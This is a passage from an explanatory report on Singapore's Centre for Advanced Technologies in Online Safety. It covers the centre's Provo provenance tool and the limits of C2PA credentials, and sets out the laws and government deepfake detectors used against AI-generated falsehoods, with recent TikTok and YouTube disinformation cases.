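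CATOS presented its provenance work again after the summit, at a closed-door workshop for Asian fact-checkers on 25 August. The workshop also covered deepfake detection and fact-checking, according to NTU's *Asian Fact-Checkers Network Conference 2026 Examines Challenges to Information Integrity*.

As of early December 2026, CATOS does not appear to have released Provo or its browser extension to the public. The user guide also suggests a limited trial, since users get their username and password by email and log in at a commercial cloud host's address, not on the centre's own website. The guide may describe an old version, and CATOS could have widened access without announcing it. But no publisher has publicly said that it signs with Provo. Mediacorp is the most likely candidate, because it is on A*STAR's list of adopters.

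### What a credential can't show

A valid credential shows who signed a file and what they stated about it. The signature will still be valid if a photographer stages a scene or a newsroom misunderstands the picture it signs, so editors still need to check their sources. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that a C2PA credential can document how someone produced a file but can't verify that the event in the picture took place.

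The statements can also be wrong if the device that made them was insecure. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance, because its owner may be able to tamper with the signing process. They recommend that manufacturers protect the process in a sealed part of the hardware. Version 2.3 of the standard added security levels for certificates, so checking tools can distinguish a well-protected signer from a poorly protected one.

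A missing credential doesn't show that an image or video is fake, because most genuine ones never had a credential and platforms remove the credentials from many of the rest. This limits what Provo could do about a scam like the deepfake of Lee Hsien Loong. The scammer would post the video unsigned, and a viewer's software would find no manifest, as with most genuine videos. Provo would be more useful to the person or broadcaster the scammer imitates, who could sign real videos and point the public to them. A missing signature would be suspicious only if they signed every video and the platform preserved the signatures.

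Advocates of provenance have disagreed about whether readers should distrust unsigned files. Paquin hoped that pictures without credentials would one day look as suspicious as websites without a secure connection. In the Microsoft report he co-wrote, the team instead wanted labels designed so that people would not dismiss authentic pictures just because they lacked a record. The team's approach seems safer while so few publishers sign their files, because a witness with an ordinary phone may have the only genuine footage of an event.

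### How readers interpret authenticity labels

CATOS has begun to study this problem for Singapore. At the summit, Lim gave a talk on designing trust and authenticity labels for local users. CATOS does not appear to have published results, so there is no local evidence yet on whether readers would notice Provo's label, understand it or mistake it for a guarantee of truth.

Research elsewhere gives reasons to test the label before a wide release. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a study by Gamage and colleagues, which found that the wording, placement and appearance of an AI label changed what users thought it meant. A reader could therefore take the "Cr" logo on Provo's images as a copyright mark, a sign of AI use or a stamp of approval, depending on how the page presents it.

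The same review describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and attributed some of them to AI. The attribution reduced trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. The experiment concerned text, not news photographs, but readers of Provo's labels would also see a mix of signed and unsigned pictures. It would be worth testing whether the labels make people trust the unsigned pictures less, and whether this differs between Singapore's language groups.

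### What the OpenAI and Google tools leave for Provo

Within ten days of the summit, OpenAI and Google both announced ways for the public to check provenance. OpenAI launched a preview of a website where anyone can upload an image to check whether OpenAI's tools generated it. The site looks for Content Credentials and for SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google. In July 2026 OpenAI extended the tool to audio. If the tool finds neither signal, the result is inconclusive, because someone may have removed them.

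Google's plans cover more of the web. Tarre (2026) reported in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* that the Gemini app could already check for SynthID, that Google was rolling out a check for Content Credentials in the app, and that both checks would come to Google Search and the Chrome browser. Users would be able to see whether a picture was an unaltered camera original or which tools had modified it. Google's Pixel 10 phone also attaches credentials to the photographs it takes.

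Adobe already offered a free Chrome extension that did much of what Provo's was meant to do. Adobe's *Chrome browser extension overview* says the extension displays the Content Credentials on images on any website. Because the standard is open, Adobe's and Google's tools should also be able to read a manifest made with Provo, although they may not recognise the signer. Singapore readers may therefore not need a separate extension, unless Provo's explains labels better or uses a list of trusted local publishers.

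Provo has a clearer purpose for publishers. OpenAI's checker can show that an image came from ChatGPT, but not that a photograph came from a particular Singapore newsroom. Google can show a newsroom's credential only if the newsroom has attached one. A small Tamil or Malay publisher may have no engineer to set up certificates and signing software. CATOS could offer such a publisher a simple tool, local help and an identity check that readers in Singapore recognise.

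Public bodies that want to use the standard may not have to go through CATOS. On 18 May 2026 HTX (2026), the government's science and technology agency for policing and other home affairs work, announced its own two-year agreement with Adobe, which includes a C2PA proof of concept for verifying images and documents.

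## What the centre contributes to Singapore's handling of AI-generated content

CATOS builds tools, but it can't order anyone to remove, correct or label anything. Ministers, the police and several regulators hold those powers. The centre therefore affects Singapore's handling of AI-generated content only as far as those bodies, newsrooms or platforms use its software and expertise.

### Who can order a correction or removal

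In a reply to Parliament on 2 March 2026, MDDI (2026) listed several laws that the government can use against AI-generated falsehoods and other harmful content. On 6 May MDDI (2026) set out the legal tests for POFMA and the Online Criminal Harms Act. The main powers are these:

| Who can act | Under what | On what ground | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers | POFMA | Someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore, and acting is in the public interest | A correction, or in some cases removal or blocking |
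| Police | Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 | Reasonable suspicion that online activity furthers a listed crime, or suspicion that it prepares for a scam or cyberattack | Blocking of access for users in Singapore |
| Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the media regulator | Codes of Practice for Online Safety; Broadcasting Act | Users' exposure to harmful content on designated social media and app stores; egregious content | Systems that reduce exposure; blocking of access |
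| Returning officer, who oversees an election | 2024 amendment to the election laws | Digitally made or altered election advertising misrepresents a candidate | A correction, removal or blocking during the election period |
| Ministry of Home Affairs (MHA) | Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act | Content or accounts form part of a hostile information campaign | Blocking of the content or accounts in Singapore |
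| Online Safety Commission | Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 | Online harm to a victim, such as harassment or abuse of intimate images | Removal of content, or restrictions on the perpetrator |

The description of the returning officer's role is based on the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill (No 29/2024)*. The Online Safety Commission, the newest of these bodies, opened on 29 June 2026, according to the Ministry of Law's *Parliamentary debates, press releases and other media materials*. The Bill that created it covered 13 categories of harm, the law firm Bird & Bird reported in *Singapore*.

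K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, told Parliament in August that designated services must also detect and remove deepfakes used in scams themselves, partly by using facial recognition (MHA, *Capabilities to detect and prevent communications of real-time deepfake impersonations*, 2026). He did not mention CATOS or say whose software the services use.

### When a legal order needs a detector

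Most of these powers depend on whether content is false, criminal or harmful, not on whether AI made it, which limits the legal need for a tool like Sleuth.

In July 2026 Melvin Yong, a member of Parliament, asked how many reports of deepfakes impersonating public figures, businesses or government agencies the police had received in two years. Shanmugam replied, in MHA's *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* (2026), that the police do not keep that count. Identifying AI-generated content typically takes detailed forensic work, which may be inconclusive and which an investigation may not need. If the police reasonably suspect that a video furthers a scam, they can have it blocked whether or not AI made it.

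Singapore has no police count of deepfake cases with which to judge whether the centre's work is reducing them. A cheap detector might make such a count possible, but the count would include the detector's errors.

In many cases, officials can also use POFMA without a detector. In *Bill to combat digitally manipulated content tabled*, a ministry spokesperson told The New Paper that the government uses the law when it knows the facts, for instance after a false claim about housing prices. Officials can check such a claim against their own records, regardless of how someone made the video containing it.

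The election law is the clearest exception, because it covers only digitally generated or manipulated advertising. The same spokesperson said the government would find it much harder to establish what a candidate did or did not say, so the candidate has to come forward. Officials then combine the candidate's declaration with a technical assessment that uses commercial and in-house tools, according to the independent news site The Online Citizen (2024).

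GovTech deployed its own detector, INDEPTH, to support this law at the 2025 general election, according to GovTech's *Deepfakes and the Crisis of Credibility* (2026). This is the closest known link between a detector and a legal power in Singapore, but GovTech does not report that INDEPTH's results led to any order. There may have been little to act on, since Teo later said that AI-generated content in the campaign was mostly entertainment, such as memes and parody videos (*Remarks By Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Press Club Awards 2025*).

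There is no public evidence that a result from a CATOS tool has supported an order under any of these laws. It could have happened unannounced, because the government keeps the performance of its detectors secret and has not explained how it uses their results in individual cases.

### INDEPTH, AlchemiX and the division of work

At least two other government agencies build deepfake detectors. Public officers use INDEPTH, which GovTech developed with MDDI, to check audio, video and images for signs of manipulation and to sort large volumes of suspicious material quickly. HTX, the home affairs technology agency, built AlchemiX for investigators.

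*HTX showcases deepfake detection capabilities at INTERPOL conference* (Yap, 2025) reports that AlchemiX looks for physical inconsistencies, analyses several faces in one scene and checks audio for irregularities over time. Like Sleuth, it highlights the manipulated segments of a clip. Investigators have an extra reason to want this feature, because forensic examiners need methods they can explain and repeat.

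A case from September 2026 is a rare public example of AlchemiX in use. After floods in Nepal, a TikTok post showed AI-generated pictures of four missing Singaporeans alongside real photographs of three others. HTX engineers ran the fake pictures through AlchemiX, which found traces of AI generation and face morphing, according to *TikTok removes AI images of Singaporeans missing in Nepal floods* (Sun, 2026).

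There was also evidence besides the detector's result. A travel agency had posted photographs of the four on Facebook three days before the TikTok post, so anyone could compare the two sets. The husband of one missing woman also noticed that her picture showed a black mark on her forehead, when she would only wear a red one. TikTok removed the post for breaking its rules a day after the Straits Times wrote about it. By then it had more than 150,000 views. Sun does not link the removal to the AlchemiX result.

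The government has not published how GovTech, HTX and CATOS divide the work. Judging by their users, GovTech serves public agencies in general, HTX serves the police and other home affairs services, and CATOS does research and also supplies newsrooms. Their roles overlap considerably, since staff at some public agencies also use Sleuth, according to Marketing-Interactive.

CATOS may contribute to INDEPTH, though neither GovTech nor A*STAR has said that the platform contains a CATOS engine. MDDI steers the centre's research programme and helped to develop INDEPTH, and A*STAR names GovTech as an adopter of the centre's technology. GovTech also calls INDEPTH an "integrated deepfake detection hub", which suggests that it could hold engines from several suppliers.

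The Defence Science and Technology Agency, GovTech and HTX also seek deepfake detectors from companies. They are partners in Cap Vista's *Challenge Statements*, an undated call that invites suppliers to a free one-month trial, followed by a one-year subscription if the trial succeeds. Two of the three agencies are on A*STAR's list of CATOS adopters, so adopting a CATOS tool did not rule out buying a detector elsewhere. They may want several detectors because each misses different fakes, or the CATOS tools they adopted may not be deepfake detectors.

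HTX's work on provenance also overlaps with that of CATOS. In its trial with Adobe, HTX plans to combine C2PA records with its own watermarking. HTX and CATOS could usefully share this work, but HTX did not mention the centre when it announced the trial.

### The AI presenters on TikTok

In July 2026 the broadcaster CNA reported finding about 500 TikTok videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia, which had drawn more than 3 million views (*AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok*, 2026). They came from a network of at least 30 accounts, which had posted over 550 videos between October 2025 and June 2026. More than 98% of the videos were AI-generated or altered, according to Thairath Online's *Warning! Network Using AI-Generated Beautiful Women Spreads Fake News Targeting Multiple Countries* (2026). One story described a trip that never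 took place, in which Singapore's foreign minister pleaded with China and Indonesia not to open a shipping route that bypassed Singapore's port.

A detector could have flagged some of the videos. Cole (2026) noted in *AI deepfake MCs are fooling millions on TikTok with fake news* that many had distorted lip movements and very little head movement. Sleuth's lip-sync engine might catch the distorted lip movements. But detecting an AI presenter would not prove that the news is false, because honest publishers can use them too.

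The centre's fact-checker assesses the claim itself, but it might not have found enough evidence for a verdict until the ministry or a newsroom denied the story.

The strongest sign of manipulation was the pattern across accounts. Cole reported that half the accounts shared the same audio recordings, and Thairath Online described accounts reusing scripts and faces and posting clips at similar times. Experts at Nanyang Technological University advised looking for such patterns instead of judging each video by eye. None of the main CATOS platforms appears designed to find coordinated accounts, though the planned system for scanning social media might help.

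Provenance would have helped less. Viewers would have learned nothing from a missing credential, as with the deepfake of Lee Hsien Loong, and the foreign ministry could not have responded with a signed recording because the meeting never happened.

Singapore's laws allowed more than one response. The story about the minister was a false statement of fact, so POFMA could apply if a minister considered a correction in the public interest. The foreign interference law has a closer precedent. In July 2024 MHA used it for the first time against a network, directing five platforms to block 95 accounts spreading claims that China controlled Singapore, according to Asia News Network's *S’pore orders social media sites to block 95 accounts* (2024). If the TikTok videos involved a crime, the police could also have required the platform to hand over the uploaders' data, as MDDI (2026) told Parliament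 that month.

The known response was much smaller. CNA gave TikTok information about the network, and TikTok then shut down two sample accounts for breaking its rules on deceptive behaviour. Thairath Online mentions no government order and no CATOS tool. CNA belongs to Mediacorp, a CATOS partner, so its journalists may have had access to the centre's software, but they could also have found the repeated scripts and voices without it.

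Two weeks later, CNA's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (2026) described a case better suited to deepfake detection. The videos used the likeness of Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, to mix praise of Singapore with falsehoods, and had drawn more than 1 million views. Because they imitated a real person, software could compare them with genuine recordings of Ma's face and voice.

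People may keep watching a video even after a correct warning that it is AI-generated. In NUS Computing's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube*, Anthony Tung, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, used the phrase "detection does not equal rejection" to explain why viewers stay with videos they half suspect are synthetic. In that case, a detector would reduce the audience only if the platform also removed the videos or stopped recommending them.

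Platforms are also building their own tools to counter this kind of imitation. In November 2026, TikTok launched a tool that lets politicians and accounts with many followers find and report AI-generated content that uses their image without consent (CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026)). It could help public figures who are imitated on TikTok, but not people targeted by a story that an invented presenter tells.

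Some of the year's other disinformation did not need AI. In late November, CNA found over 180 videos from CTi News, a Taiwanese broadcaster, that repeated inaccurate or unsubstantiated claims about Singapore or distorted real events (CNA, *Distorted ‘facts’, personal attacks*, 2026). The fact-checker is the only one of the centre's tools that would address false claims from a real presenter at a real broadcaster.

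The scale of such campaigns also makes them difficult for any tool that handles one file at a time. In October, CNA found close to 400 posts containing falsehoods about Singapore and Indonesia that had drawn nearly 12 million views across several platforms (CNA's *Coordinated disinformation campaigns target Singapore over Indonesia markets and made-up meeting* (2026)).

### Why labels are still voluntary in most cases

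Singapore has no general requirement to label AI-generated content. MDDI kept the possibility open in three replies to Parliament in 2026:

- On 25 February a member asked whether IMDA would require watermarks from high-risk AI tools. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing, and pointed to its guidelines and testing tools.
- On 7 July MDDI said it was following standards for watermarking and provenance, was in contact with C2PA, and would assess how well they suited Singapore.
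- On 5 August a member asked about labels like those in the EU's AI Act. MDDI (2026) replied that it would monitor developments abroad, track how mature the standards were, and assess whether to make them mandatory.

In its August reply, MDDI went slightly further than in the other two by naming a mandate as a possible outcome, but it set no date. It did not mention CATOS in any of the three replies, although the centre would be an obvious source of advice. The centre's newsroom work with C2PA could give the government local evidence on whether the standard is ready.

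CATOS has at least given officials a place to discuss legislation on AI-generated content. At its summit in May, Jasmin Lau, minister of state at MDDI, called provenance technologies important but said Singapore was being conservative about legislation because of its complexities, the Content Authenticity Initiative reported. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, argued at the same event that legislation should back both provenance and detection.

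Narrower rules have not filled the gap. IMDA's two online safety codes require designated services to reduce users' exposure to harmful content, whether or not AI made it, but do not require labels on all AI-generated content. In 2024 MDDI also announced a planned code on manipulated content (*New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections*). Its August 2026 reply on labels mentions only the two existing codes, so the planned one may not be in force. For advertisements, the trade ministry said it had no plans to require labels on AI-generated content about products and services, because consumer law already covers misleading claims (MTI's *Written reply to PQ on introducing clear disclosure requirements or labelling standards*).

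Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can recognise it, and requires organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose them, with some exceptions. Companies are converging on C2PA to comply with this law and a similar one in California, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label*, whose author works for a provenance company. The argument for a mandate is that voluntary labels leave large gaps. One reason to wait is that a mandate mainly affects companies that obey it, and another is that it may fix a standard in law before platforms reliably preserve the labels. Tung pointed out that tools like those behind the Jack Ma videos now run on an ordinary desktop, beyond the reach of platforms' safeguards (NUS Computing's *Jack Ma spreading misinformation, or is he?*). Waiting does Singapore little harm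 if global companies label their output everywhere, but more if they do so only where the law requires it.

### Criticism of the state's powers over falsehoods

POFMA's critics object partly to whom ministers target. In early 2026, journalists exposed nearly 300 AI-generated YouTube videos, most of them about Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, with some claiming he had fallen from power. Ministers issued no POFMA order. The Online Citizen's *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong* (2026) contrasted this with the 89 cases in which ministers had used the law since 2019, most of them against politicians, independent media and activists. When Parliament debated the law, ministers had described bots, fake accounts and foreign operations as the main threat.

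The number of cases comes from official data, but the description of the targets comes from the site, which is in one of the groups it describes. Even so, the contrast is a fair challenge to the government, because the YouTube videos closely matched the threat ministers had described.

MDDI (2026) said it had not acted because people in Singapore would recognise the stories as entirely made up, and because YouTube had already removed most of the videos and accounts the government knew about. New ones had appeared since, and the ministry said it would work with platforms to investigate them. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the videos had Mandarin voiceovers and traditional Chinese subtitles. Singapore uses simplified characters, so residents may not have been the only intended audience.

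Sylvia Lim then asked whether the government tests such videos on vulnerable groups before deciding that they are obviously fabricated. In its reply of 6 May, MDDI said no single factor decides whether it intervenes. It accepted that some people are less confident at telling fact from falsehood, and pointed to public education, including workshops for older people. It did not say that it runs such tests. CATOS already studies how local users interpret labels, so it could help by showing similar groups a sample of the videos.

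A correction order might not have worked well either. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that an official correction in English may never reach people who watched a false video in Mandarin. The people behind the video could also present the correction as an attempt to suppress the truth. A crisis would leave even less time to reach the right audience. The government says its existing powers cover crises. In September, MDDI (2026) told Parliament that POFMA may apply to falsehoods spread through AI-generated images, including fabricated satellite pictures.

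He Ting Ru, the opposition member who had asked about detector accuracy in 2024, objected in *Speech on Online Safety Relief and Accountability Bill* to Online Safety Commission procedures that would make the commissioner the final arbiter. She also said some definitions of online harm needed refining. Her party wanted the Commission to report on its work so that the public could understand the harms and have more confidence in the response. If those reports covered the use of detectors, they could show whether any order had relied on one.
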